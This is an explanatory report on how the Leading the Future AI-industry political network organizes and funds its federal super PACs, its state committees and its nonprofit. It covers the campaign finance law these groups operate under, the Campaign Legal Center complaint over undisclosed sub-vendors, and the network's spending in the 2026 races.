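# How the Leading the Future political network is organized: its super PACs, state committees and nonprofit

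## What is Leading the Future, and what may each part of it legally do?

Leading the Future (LTF) is a U.S. political network that backs candidates who favor light, national rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and opposes candidates who want stricter ones. It launched on August 25, 2025, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Most of its publicly reported money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network consists of several federal super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to federal candidates), committees that operate under state election law, and a nonprofit called Build American AI.

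LTF's central policy aim is a single federal framework that would override state AI laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of political money. The network appeared just after an attempt to stop state rules through Congress had failed. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed and the Senate removed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounted in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. A Republican consultant and a Democratic one run the network. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republican campaigns, and was Mitt Romney's digital director. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose success LTF hopes to repeat.

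From its launch, Leading the Future planned to combine different types of legal entities. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a reprint of the launch announcement, describes a "structured ecosystem" of federal and state super PACs and 501(c)(4) "social welfare" nonprofits. The super PACs would spend for and against candidates in primaries and general elections. The nonprofits would develop policy, publish scorecards of legislators, organize supporters and answer critics. The network would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

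### Donors and organizations

LTF announced more than $100 million in commitments at its launch, but the gifts came in stages. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which the parent super PAC filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $50.1 million from donors between August 15 and December 31, 2025: $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI itself is not on the list. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million in February 2026, which brought the committee's total to $75.1 million by Citation Needed's count.

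The firm's $50 million gift is easy to count twice. FEC rules require a partnership to attribute a gift to its partners, so the gift appears once under the firm's name and again, half each, under the names of Andreessen and Horowitz. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), in which the watchdog group accuses two of the network's super PACs of breaking disclosure law, lists the same $50 million both as a gift from the firm and as $25 million from each founder.

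The complaint also gives the dates on which the first three committees registered. The parent did so ten days before the public launch.

| Organization | Legal form | Start | Field of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (the parent super PAC) | Federal super PAC | Registered August 15, 2025 | Collects the largest gifts and funds other committees |
| American Mission | Federal super PAC | Registered August 20, 2025 | Republican candidates |
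| Think Big | Federal super PAC | Registered October 15, 2025 | Democratic candidates |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Became public October 2025 | Issue advocacy |
| Building the Future | Federal super PAC | Became public August 2026 | Candidates who support data centers |
| State committees, such as American Mission Florida | Committees under state law | Varies | State races |

Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) brought the nonprofit Build American AI to light. Ten months later, Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had announced its own super PAC, Building the Future. Another committee's link to the network, that of Race for the Future, is doubtful. Transformer's *Race for the Future* (2026), a page in a campaign finance tracker, lists it as part of the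 network, but the committee had raised and spent nothing in the periods the tracker covers, and Citation Needed's map omits it.

### Why a super PAC may take unlimited gifts

Before 2010, federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to urge a vote for or against a candidate. It also capped what a person could give to a political committee, usually at $5,000 a year. Two court decisions removed both restrictions for groups that stay independent of candidates.

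In *Citizens United v. FEC* (January 2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent corporate spending. The majority reasoned that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and it defined corruption narrowly, as an exchange of money for official favors. It held that a group that plans its advertising without the candidate has made no such exchange, so the government has no sufficient reason to stop it. Justice John Paul Stevens disputed this narrow definition in his dissent. He argued that officeholders know who paid for the advertisements that helped them, and that gratitude or special access can corrupt without an explicit deal.

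Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the $5,000 cap could not apply to contributions to a group that makes only independent expenditures. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to such a group. Both courts upheld disclosure requirements. The government did not appeal the ruling on contribution limits.

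*SpeechNow* concerned gifts from individuals. In July 2010 the FEC applied both decisions in an advisory opinion for a group called Commonsense Ten, confirming that a committee of this kind could accept unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees. The parent super PAC can finance the rest of the network because such committees may accept unlimited money from one another. The law caps gifts between ordinary committees to stop donors from passing money through several of them to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. A super PAC cannot give to federal candidates at all, so a large transfer to one does not create that risk. Campaign Legal Center records that the parent sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and no legal limit applied to the amount.

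Common control makes no difference to super PACs either, because they have no contribution limits to share. Ordinary PACs under the same control share one set of limits, so that nobody can multiply a limit by founding more committees. Super PACs still may not accept money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or corporations chartered by Congress.

### Independent and coordinated spending

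This freedom depends on independence from candidates. An independent expenditure pays for a message that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate, and the spender must not have coordinated the message with a campaign or party committee. "Vote for Smith" is express advocacy, but "Call Senator Smith and tell her to pass the AI bill" ordinarily is not.

Coordination has a narrower meaning in FEC regulations than in everyday use. An outside group's message counts as coordinated only if it meets three tests, covering payment, content and conduct. The payment test is met if someone other than the candidate paid for at least part of the message. The content test covers, among other things, express advocacy, the reuse of a campaign's own material, and public advertising that names a House or Senate candidate in that candidate's district or state within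 90 days of an election. The conduct test is met if the campaign requested or suggested the message, was materially involved in decisions about it, or had substantial discussions with the spender about the campaign's plans. It can also be met if a shared vendor or former campaign employee passes useful inside information to the spender.

A message that meets all three tests is legally a contribution to the candidate. An ordinary PAC may make such contributions up to its limit, but a super PAC may not make any, so any coordinated advertisement by LTF's committees is illegal, whatever it costs.

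The rules allow much contact between campaigns and super PACs. Candidates may appear at a super PAC's fundraising events if they do not themselves ask for unlimited contributions. A campaign may post its preferred message and footage on a public web page, and a super PAC may base an advertisement on them, because the FEC does not treat a notice to the whole public as a request to one spender. In 2024 the FEC also concluded that door-to-door canvassing is not a public communication, the category to which the content test applies, so groups may plan a canvass together with a campaign.

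The rule on shared vendors is relevant to LTF because its leaders are consultants. Targeted Victory has served more than 1,000 campaigns and organizations, according to the launch announcement. A vendor may work for both a candidate and an outside group, but it violates the rule if it worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days and uses or passes on nonpublic information that matters to the group's advertisement. A firm can protect itself with a written firewall that keeps the two teams apart. Outsiders can check for shared vendors only if they know which firms a committee hired, which is one reason the reporting rules matter.

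### What a super PAC must report

A super PAC reports to the FEC on a regular schedule. It must name every donor who gives more than $200 in a year and every recipient it pays more than $200, with dates and amounts. It must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before the vote.

A political committee must name the recipients of its payments, but not always the firms those recipients pay in turn. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to itemize its media vendor's payments to other firms (sub-vendors). The FEC relied on the facts that the vendor was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. In later cases the FEC refused to extend the exemption to companies that merely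 passed money along. One case involved Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate who had paid for phone bank services through his media firm so that his reports would not show a company with links to the white supremacist David Duke.

Campaign Legal Center argues that Think Big and American Mission each send nearly all their money to a single company that fails the Mondale conditions. It is hard to predict how the FEC would rule. In a 2022 case, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint because they thought a committee must report whom its vendor pays only when the vendor is a pure conduit. Campaign Legal Center considers that view mistaken. The earlier cases give its position some support, since the FEC also considered how closely the vendor and the campaign were tied.

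### What a 501(c)(4) may do

Different rules apply to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The tax code requires such a group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. Treasury regulations require only that it do so "primarily", and they don't count campaigning for or against candidates as social welfare. A 501(c)(4) may therefore do election work as long as that is not its primary activity.

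Nobody has defined "primary" in numbers. Many tax lawyers treat half of annual spending as the limit for election work, and cautious ones advise 40 percent or less. Under the higher limit, a nonprofit that spent $50 million in a year could put almost $25 million into elections. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed a clearer rule in 2013 but withdrew it after objections from left and right. Congress has since used spending bills to keep the agency from writing another.

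Which spending counts toward the election share is also uncertain. The IRS judges each message by its circumstances. A message is more likely to count if it names a candidate, runs close to an election, targets voters in a contested race, or stresses an issue that divides the candidates. It is less likely to count if it is linked to a pending vote in the legislature. A legislative scorecard of the kind LTF planned could count or not, depending on when and to whom the nonprofit sends it. A gift to a super PAC clearly counts as election spending.

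A 501(c)(4) faces no such limit on lobbying. It may spend its whole budget urging legislators to pass or reject bills, as long as the bills relate to its purpose. It can therefore push for a federal AI law year-round and count the money as social welfare spending.

The nonprofit files an annual public return, Form 990, which reports its total revenue and spending, senior staff pay, grants to other groups, and political and lobbying expenses. The public version does not name donors, and since 2020 the IRS has not collected their names from 501(c)(4) groups, although the groups must keep them on file. With the standard extension, a group that uses the calendar year can file its 2025 return as late as mid-November 2026, after the midterm elections.

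A nonprofit that spends money on elections may have to name some of its donors. If it spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures, it must report them to the FEC and name donors who gave more than $200 for that purpose. For years an FEC regulation let groups name only donors who had paid for a specific advertisement, which in practice meant almost nobody. A federal court struck down the regulation in 2018, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in 2020. Groups still don't have to name donors who give for their general work. Similar rules apply to broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate in the last 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election, once a group has spent more than $10,000 on them. If electing candidates becomes a group's major purpose, it must register as a political committee and disclose its donors as other committees do.

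Donors can also set their own conditions. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a rival network that supports tighter AI rules, on the condition that none of it go to elections.

### When a nonprofit funds a super PAC

If a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives $5 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit's name and address, the date and the amount, but not the people who funded the nonprofit. The nonprofit doesn't have to file its own spending report with the FEC, because it made a contribution rather than an independent expenditure. The one remaining legal restraint is the ban on giving in another person's name. It applies when someone uses the nonprofit as a front for a particular gift, which is difficult to prove when the nonprofit has other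 income and other work.

The super PAC Building the Future may become an example of donors funding a super PAC through a nonprofit without being named. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) showed $2.51 million in independent expenditures by December 1, 2026, but no receipts through September 30, so the spending was public before its funding source was. If Build American AI provided the money, the super PAC's later reports will name Build American AI but not its donors.

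Comparing the network's own totals with the federal donor lists gives a rough idea of how much money those lists leave out. In April 2026 LTF said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The parent's $75.1 million, plus $500,000 that the investor Ron Conway gave to Think Big and $250,000 that American Mission received from a company of the investor Joe Lonsdale, comes to about $76 million, which leaves some $64 million. Part of that may have been pledges, and part may have gone to state committees, which report elsewhere. But the nonprofit probably accounts for much of it, since Axios put its cash at about $50 million in August. There was a similar gap at the end of 2025, when the whole operation held $70 million, according to the news outlet NOTUS, and the three super PACs then in existence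 had just under $50 million of it.

### Rulings and vacancies in 2025 and 2026

The largest change in federal campaign finance law in this period came on June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*. The 6–3 decision lets parties spend unlimited amounts on their candidates' behalf (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026). It does not apply to super PACs, so LTF's committees must stay as independent of candidates as before. It also does not let LTF's donors give similar sums through the parties, because the limits on individual gifts to parties were not part of the case and still stand (Winger, *U.S. Supreme Court Expands the Ability of Political Parties to Spend*, 2026). In 2025–26 a person could give $44,300 a year to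 a national party committee's main account, far less than the $12.5 million that each of the Brockmans gave LTF.

Enforcement changed more than the rules did. The FEC has six seats and needs four members to open an investigation, impose a penalty, write a regulation or issue an advisory opinion. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, before LTF existed, and CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* reported that it was down to two members in the fall of 2026. Committees still had to file reports, and staff still published them, but the commissioners could not act on a complaint such as Campaign Legal Center's.

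The Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026 on a package of more than 100 nominations that would restore the Federal Election Commission's quorum, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* names the two FEC nominees as the Republican lawyers Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. The commission would then have four members, the minimum for a quorum, so any decision to investigate would need all four votes.

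The table below compares the legal forms at the federal level, with the limits for 2025–26. It includes a traditional PAC for contrast, although none appears on the map of LTF's organizations.

| | Traditional PAC | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give | Individuals and other PACs; no corporate or union general funds | Individuals, companies, unions, nonprofits and other committees; no foreign nationals or federal contractors | Anyone, but foreign money may not pay for election spending |
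| How much | $5,000 a year from each person | No limit | No limit |
| Gifts to federal candidates | Up to $5,000 per election for an established PAC with several candidates | None | None, if incorporated |
| Independent expenditures | No limit | No limit | Allowed, if election work is not the primary activity |
| Lobbying | Outside its tax-exempt purpose | Outside its tax-exempt purpose | No limit, if related to its purpose |
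| Public disclosure of donors | Everyone who gives more than $200 a year | Everyone who gives more than $200 a year; for a nonprofit donor, only the nonprofit's name | Generally none, except donors who gave for reportable election spending |
| Main regulator | FEC | FEC | IRS; FEC for election spending |

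## How do the federal super PACs divide the work and the money?

The parent super PAC collects the network's largest gifts and holds most of the cash, but it does not buy campaign ads. It passes money in installments to Think Big and American Mission, which pay for the ads. A single quarterly FEC report shows this arrangement.

### The parent's accounts for January to March 2026

Leading the Future, the parent super PAC, began the year with $39.27 million, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). On February 11, Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave it $25 million, the only gift it received that quarter. On February 24, it sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission. On March 4, it sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee.

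| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening cash | $39,271,172 |
| Gift from Andreessen Horowitz's management company | + $25,000,000 |
| Bank interest | + $225,222 |
| To Think Big | – $5,000,000 |
| To American Mission | – $5,000,000 |
| To American Mission Florida | – $3,000,000 |
| Operating costs | – $351,524 |
| Independent expenditures | $0 |
| Closing cash | $51,144,870 |

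Interest income covered almost two-thirds of the parent's operating costs. About four-fifths of those costs ($279,372) went to Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, for legal fees and for consulting on strategy, communications and management. Most of the rest was for insurance and compliance consultants.

The committees also share managers. Britney Gonzalez, who signed the report as the parent's treasurer, is also American Mission's treasurer. Think Big's treasurer is Josh Vlasto, one of the two consultants who run the network.

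### Transfers and spending through the election

The February transfers repeated two that the parent had made in the same amounts on December 15, 2025, according to Transformer. NOTUS reported that the parent also gave $5 million to the nonprofit Build American AI in 2025, but the parent didn't spend enough that year to cover it. It took in $50.3 million and had $39.27 million left at the end of the year, so it spent about $11 million, of which $10 million went to the two super PACs. If the nonprofit did receive $5 million in 2025, most of it must have come from somewhere else.

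Between April and June, the parent super PAC sent another $10 million to each party-focused super PAC and finished the quarter with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That brought each one's total to $20 million. Think Big's total rose to $24.5 million by October 14, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Bellingcat's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives a lower figure of $20 million for each, which matches the transfers through June and apparently leaves out Think Big's last $4.5 million.

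The network spent most of its advertising money early. Think Big and American Mission had reported $9.1 million in independent expenditures by the end of April. By June 22, the network had spent $23.5 million on races, according to a tally by the research group OpenSecrets cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Citation Needed's total in early December was $37.6 million across 243 expenditures.

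The network's spending slowed after the primaries. It had put $7.4 million into general election races by October 26 but still had $34 million in cash in its latest reports, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Citation Needed lists the remaining cash as $0, probably because that field in its database is empty. To reach zero, the network would have had to spend or give away about $34 million in a few weeks, and its independent expenditures were nowhere near that much.

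Independent expenditures also understate the committees' total spending. Think Big had spent $23.09 million in all by October 14, but its independent expenditures totaled only $18.79 million even by December 1, so at least $4.3 million went to other things. Its reports list polling, research and several kinds of consulting among its expenses.

### Why some totals reach $125 million

Published figures for the network's fundraising run from about $75 million to more than $140 million. The highest comes from LTF's own April 2026 announcement and includes affiliated groups, some of which do not report their income to the FEC. A figure of $125 million seems to close most of the gap, but it is a counting error. Koltai attributes it to FEC filings, and Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) also uses it.

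Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, once for the firm and once for its founders, so its donor list adds up to $125.1 million if both entries count and $75.1 million if only one does.

The parent's first-quarter report shows how the duplication arises. It lists $25 million from the firm, then $12.5 million each for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, both marked "partnership attribution." Adding all three entries gives $50 million, but the form's total for contributions is $25 million, and the closing balance adds up only with that figure. Transformer's total of $75.54 million through March is slightly higher than $75.1 million because it includes bank interest.

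News reports sometimes name the founders instead of the firm, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) did with the February gift. Listing both the founders and the firm as separate donors would count the same money twice.

Transfers inside the network can also inflate the total. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million includes $5.5 million for Think Big. But $5 million of the Think Big money was the parent's first transfer, which had already been counted when the original donors gave it.

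The later figures show no sign of another large gift after February 2026. The parent's balance at the end of June was almost exactly its March balance minus the $20 million it had transferred, and Koltai's total in November implies no new money from the main donors. LTF seems to have paid for the whole federal campaign from gifts it had received by nine months before the election.

### Think Big and the campaign against Alex Bores

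The two party-focused super PACs spent similar sums very differently. Think Big spent on 17 Democrats, and 43 percent of its independent expenditures ($8.16 million) went to opposing one of them, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. Think Big supported the other 16 candidates, spending no more than $1.43 million on any of them. Bores was the only federal candidate that any of the network's super PACs spent money to oppose.

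LTF supported the final version of the RAISE Act, after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties. LTF opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. The result is hard to credit to Think Big, because more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Fortune (2026) put the spending for him by super PACs that favor AI safety rules at $19 million. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for and against Bores, which implies about $13 million in support, but he included only LTF and the rival Public First network. After the primary, Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the defeat did not remove the policy that LTF disliked.

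The rest of Think Big's work was more conventional. It spent $1.13 million on Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for the House in Utah, and similar sums on Melissa Bean in Illinois and Ritchie Torres in New York.

### American Mission's many smaller races

American Mission spent $16.3 million on independent expenditures, all supporting Republicans. Citation Needed counts 50 candidates across the network, and subtracting Think Big's 17 leaves about 33 for American Mission. It spent more than $1 million on only two of them, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina (about $2.7 million) and Julia Letlow, a Senate candidate in Louisiana ($1.2 million). It spent an average of $400,000 on each of the other 31 or so.

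One of these was Chris Gober, who ran for Congress in Texas. American Mission's online video ads for him used the phrase "MAGA warrior." Texas was an early priority, and in February 2026 Punchbowl News reported that the network would spend $5 million in Republican primaries there.

### Building the Future's late start

Building the Future, the super PAC for candidates who support data centers, began running ads only in mid-October 2026. All of its $2.51 million in independent expenditures supported Graham, on top of what American Mission spent on her. Hers was the only competitive general election race the network had spent money on by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis.

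The late start affected when voters could learn who had paid, because a super PAC names its general donors only in its periodic reports, and Transformer lists no receipts through September 30. A pre-election report later in October could have named anyone who gave in the first two weeks of that month. The next reporting period ran from October 15 to November 23, and reports were due December 3, according to the dates on another super PAC's report, MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026). So anyone who gave on October 15 or later could remain unnamed until a month after the November 3 election.

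In early December, Citation Needed's tracker still showed no receipts for Building the Future. The tracker may have been out of date, since its fundraising total for Think Big was almost a year old.

### Two companies in Delaware

The party-facing super PACs report in detail which races they spend on but disclose little about who does the work. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC about this on May 5, 2026. By the end of April, Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both committees made all their independent expenditures through these companies.

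Lantern and Summit Ridge were both formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC, and both use mailbox services in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company, no client for Lantern except Think Big, and no clients for Summit Ridge except American Mission and American Mission Florida.

The super PACs reported buying an unusually wide range of services from Lantern and Summit Ridge. Think Big's payments to Lantern covered polling, research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and consulting. American Mission even paid Summit Ridge for banking fees. Campaign Legal Center argues that a new company with one or two clients could hardly do all this itself and must be paying more established firms, whose names the public never sees.

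In Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Saurav Ghosh, who directs the group's work on federal campaign finance, offers two guesses about why those firms would want to stay unnamed. Some may fear criticism for helping to fight AI regulation. Others may worry about working for a bipartisan network, because politicians press consultants to serve only one party. Campaign Legal Center has also filed similar complaints against Lead Left PAC, which ran ads in Democratic primaries, and against the campaign of Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas.

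### When a committee must name its sub-vendors

The legal dispute is over whether Lantern and Summit Ridge meet the conditions of the FEC's 1983 Mondale opinion, which excused a campaign from listing its media firm's sub-vendors. Campaign Legal Center's case is strongest on the condition that a vendor expect to have other clients, since neither company seems to have one outside the network. The group uses the same fact to argue that the dealings are not at arm's length, because a company that exists to serve one committee and receives nearly all of its money cannot bargain with it.

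The evidence on separate staff is weaker. The group concedes that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. It infers from the matching dates and addresses that people connected with LTF set up both.

The FEC had firmer evidence in its earlier cases. It found probable cause against congressional candidate Steve Stockman's campaign for failing to list payments made through a company called Political Won Stop. A campaign official had started the company, which worked out of the campaign's headquarters. In another case, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign had used a consulting firm, C&M Strategies, to pay an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, for his support. Sorenson did no work for the firm, so the FEC treated him as the real recipient. Its lawyers added that the firm's only principal held a post in the campaign. No comparable witness or document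 has surfaced about Lantern or Summit Ridge.

These cases offer two grounds for requiring disclosure. The vendor may be too close to the committee, as in Stockman's case, or may merely have passed money along, as in Woody Jenkins's Senate campaign. In June 2022 three commissioners, Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and Trey Trainor, accepted only the second ground when they voted to dismiss a complaint against MAGA PAC. They also argued that the rules were uncertain, and pointed out that Campaign Legal Center itself had petitioned the FEC in 2021 to widen them. The group replies that its petition concerned situations the existing rule does not cover. It challenged the dismissal in court, and its appeal was still pending when it filed the complaint about LTF's committees.

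Under the broader reading, the companies' dependence on the super PACs might be enough to require disclosure. Under the narrower one, Campaign Legal Center would have to show that Lantern and Summit Ridge do no real work. If someone at Lantern plans the advertising and supervises the pollsters, for example, the company is more than a conduit, even with a single client. Whether the companies do real work cannot be determined from the public record, but an FEC investigation could establish it. The commission needs only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred to open one, a much lower standard than proof.

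### The network's reply and the state of the case

LTF told Wired that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny, and did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The payments continued after the complaint. By late October, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million. The total of $38.7 million was more than three times the amount in the complaint.

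The FEC could not act on the case during that time because it had no quorum. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) cites an early December New York Times report that hundreds of political figures were the subjects of cases before the commission and that dozens of complaints would probably be dismissed.

The Senate vote that Greenwood expected on December 7 would restore a quorum, but it would not make an investigation likely. Even when the commission had a quorum, it often deadlocked. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reported that deadlocks blocked almost 30 investigations into Donald Trump's campaign that the FEC's own lawyers had recommended. The commission would have only four members after the vote, so a single commissioner who shares the narrower 2022 reading could stop the case against Think Big and American Mission.

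## What do the state committees and the nonprofit do?

At its launch, the network planned to start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio before the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By late 2026, nearly all of its known spending in those four states had gone to congressional races. Its best-documented state committee is in Florida, outside those four states. The nonprofit, Build American AI, also works in the states. It has far more money than the state committees and discloses far less.

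### The record in the four launch states

In New York, besides its $8.2 million campaign against Alex Bores, Think Big spent about $2 million to support two sitting House members, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, according to Citation Needed. In Illinois it spent $2.5 million on two House candidates, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean. A super PAC from the rival Public First network spent about $1 million against Jackson, Fortune (2026) reported. The network's known commitment in California was smaller, with Fox News (2026) reporting a pledge of $750,000 for House primaries in California and Washington state combined.

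Ohio is the only one of the four states where the network is known to have worked on a state issue. On August 31, 2026, Build American AI announced a campaign there in favor of data centers, eight months after the planned start.

The parent super PAC's federal reports show no payment to a state committee in any of the four states. Leading the Future paid no state committees in 2025, and its only such payment in the first quarter of 2026 went to Florida. Its balance at the end of June makes a large payment to a state committee that spring unlikely. A committee could still exist in any of the four states, funded by the nonprofit or directly by donors, but it would then appear only in that state's election records.

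In April 2026, LTF announced its first 18 endorsements for state legislatures, all of Republicans, as reported in The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026). The candidates were running in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah, and included the speakers of the Florida and Michigan houses, Daniel Perez and Matt Hall. LTF said a list of Democrats would follow soon, but in mid-August the count was still 18 Republicans, according to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). The network had endorsed nobody in New York, California or Illinois, which have Democratic legislatures and the AI laws the industry worries about most.

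Much of the AI industry's money in state races comes through groups that share some of LTF's goals but are not part of it. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California and Illinois, and Meta and Google together set up a $10 million committee called California Leads. Jenkins cites an estimate by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, that more than $20 million in AI money had reached state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google.

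All four launch states allow a committee to raise unlimited money if it spends independently of candidates. Their other rules differ.

| State | The network's known work there | A state rule that would affect a committee |
|---|---|---|
| New York | About $10 million on House races | Independent committees report large gifts and payments weekly, and within 24 hours in the last 30 days before an election |
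| California | House primaries | A committee's ads must name its top three donors of $50,000 or more |
| Illinois | $2.5 million on two House candidates | Heavy independent spending in a race removes the contribution limits for every candidate in it |
| Ohio | Data center campaign by the nonprofit | Companies may pay for independent ads but may not give to candidates |

The California rule would matter most to a network like this one, because voters would see the donors' names in the ad itself. California also requires a nonprofit to identify some of its donors once it spends more than $50,000 in a year on state elections. In Illinois, a large outside campaign against a candidate can be partly self-defeating, because the candidate may then accept unlimited contributions to respond.

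### American Mission Florida

The network's largest known investment in a state race supported Byron Donalds, a Republican member of Congress who ran for governor of Florida. The fight over state AI rules is especially active in Florida, according to WYSU (2026). The outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "AI bill of rights" that did not pass in 2026. His successor will be able to sign or veto any AI bill the legislature passes next.

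American Mission Florida registered with the state in February 2026 and lists a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address. Its chair is Bill Furst, Sarasota County's elected property appraiser since 2009, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). Suncoast Searchlight found no close ties between Furst and the AI industry and no other political committee that he chairs. Neither he nor LTF answered its questions, so his role remains unexplained.

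As of mid-April, the committee had received only one contribution, $3 million from its parent super PAC, Leading the Future. It spent $2 million on ads for Donalds in March, the month the money arrived. Leading the Future listed the $3 million in its federal report as a contribution to a "non-federal committee," separately from its transfers to Think Big and American Mission.

LTF had said it would spend $5 million on Donalds. The parent's balance at the end of June suggests it had not yet sent the other $2 million, though it could have done so later.

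#### Why use a state committee?

A federal super PAC may spend money on a state election, but it must then follow that state's law. In Florida, a group that raises or spends more than $500 in a year to elect state candidates generally has to register as a political committee and report its finances to the state. If the parent had bought the ads itself, it might have had to register and report in Florida as well as file its federal reports. A separate committee limits the state reports to money raised and spent for Florida elections. That is a likely reason for the arrangement, but LTF has not given one.

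Florida law lets such committees accept unlimited sums from people, companies and other committees. But a candidate for governor may take no more than $3,000 per election from any one donor, including a political committee. So American Mission Florida could give Donalds's campaign only $3,000 for the primary but spend $2 million on ads supporting him.

The ads must be independent for this to work. If a committee consults the candidate about an ad that urges people to vote for him, Florida treats the cost as a contribution, which would be far above the cap. Florida makes an exception when a committee's ad jointly endorses three or more candidates, and does not count the cost as a contribution to any of them. Federal law does not offer super PACs this exception.

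Members of Congress, such as Donalds, normally may not ask for contributions above the federal limits, even for state elections. A member who is running for state office may do so if state law allows the request and the money is only for that race. Donalds could therefore raise money under Florida's rules while he was still in the House.

#### What the public can see

Florida committees name their donors and the recipients of their spending. They report quarterly at first, then weekly from 60 days before the primary, and daily for a short time before the general election. Near an election, they disclose donors more often than the FEC's regular schedule requires.

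Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Suncoast Searchlight that Florida committees often move money among themselves to obscure who supports whom, and he compared the practice to money laundering. American Mission Florida's donors are easy to trace, though, because anyone who looks up its one contributor in the FEC's records finds Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. It is harder to tell who made the ads, because the committee used Summit Ridge, the Delaware company that also handles nearly all of American Mission's spending.

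#### What the money could achieve

The $2 million probably didn't change much. Donalds had Donald Trump's endorsement and a large lead in the polls, and by the end of March he had raised $22 million, more than all his Republican opponents combined. He was still the frontrunner two days before the August 18 primary.

It is also unclear what LTF would gain from Donalds's victory. Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to LTF's central aim, federal preemption of state AI laws. Jenkins reported that Donalds had signaled support for DeSantis's AI bill of rights and announced a federal bill to regulate data centers. But he also wanted Florida to lead on AI and to build more data centers. Both networks may simply have wanted to be on good terms with the likely winner.

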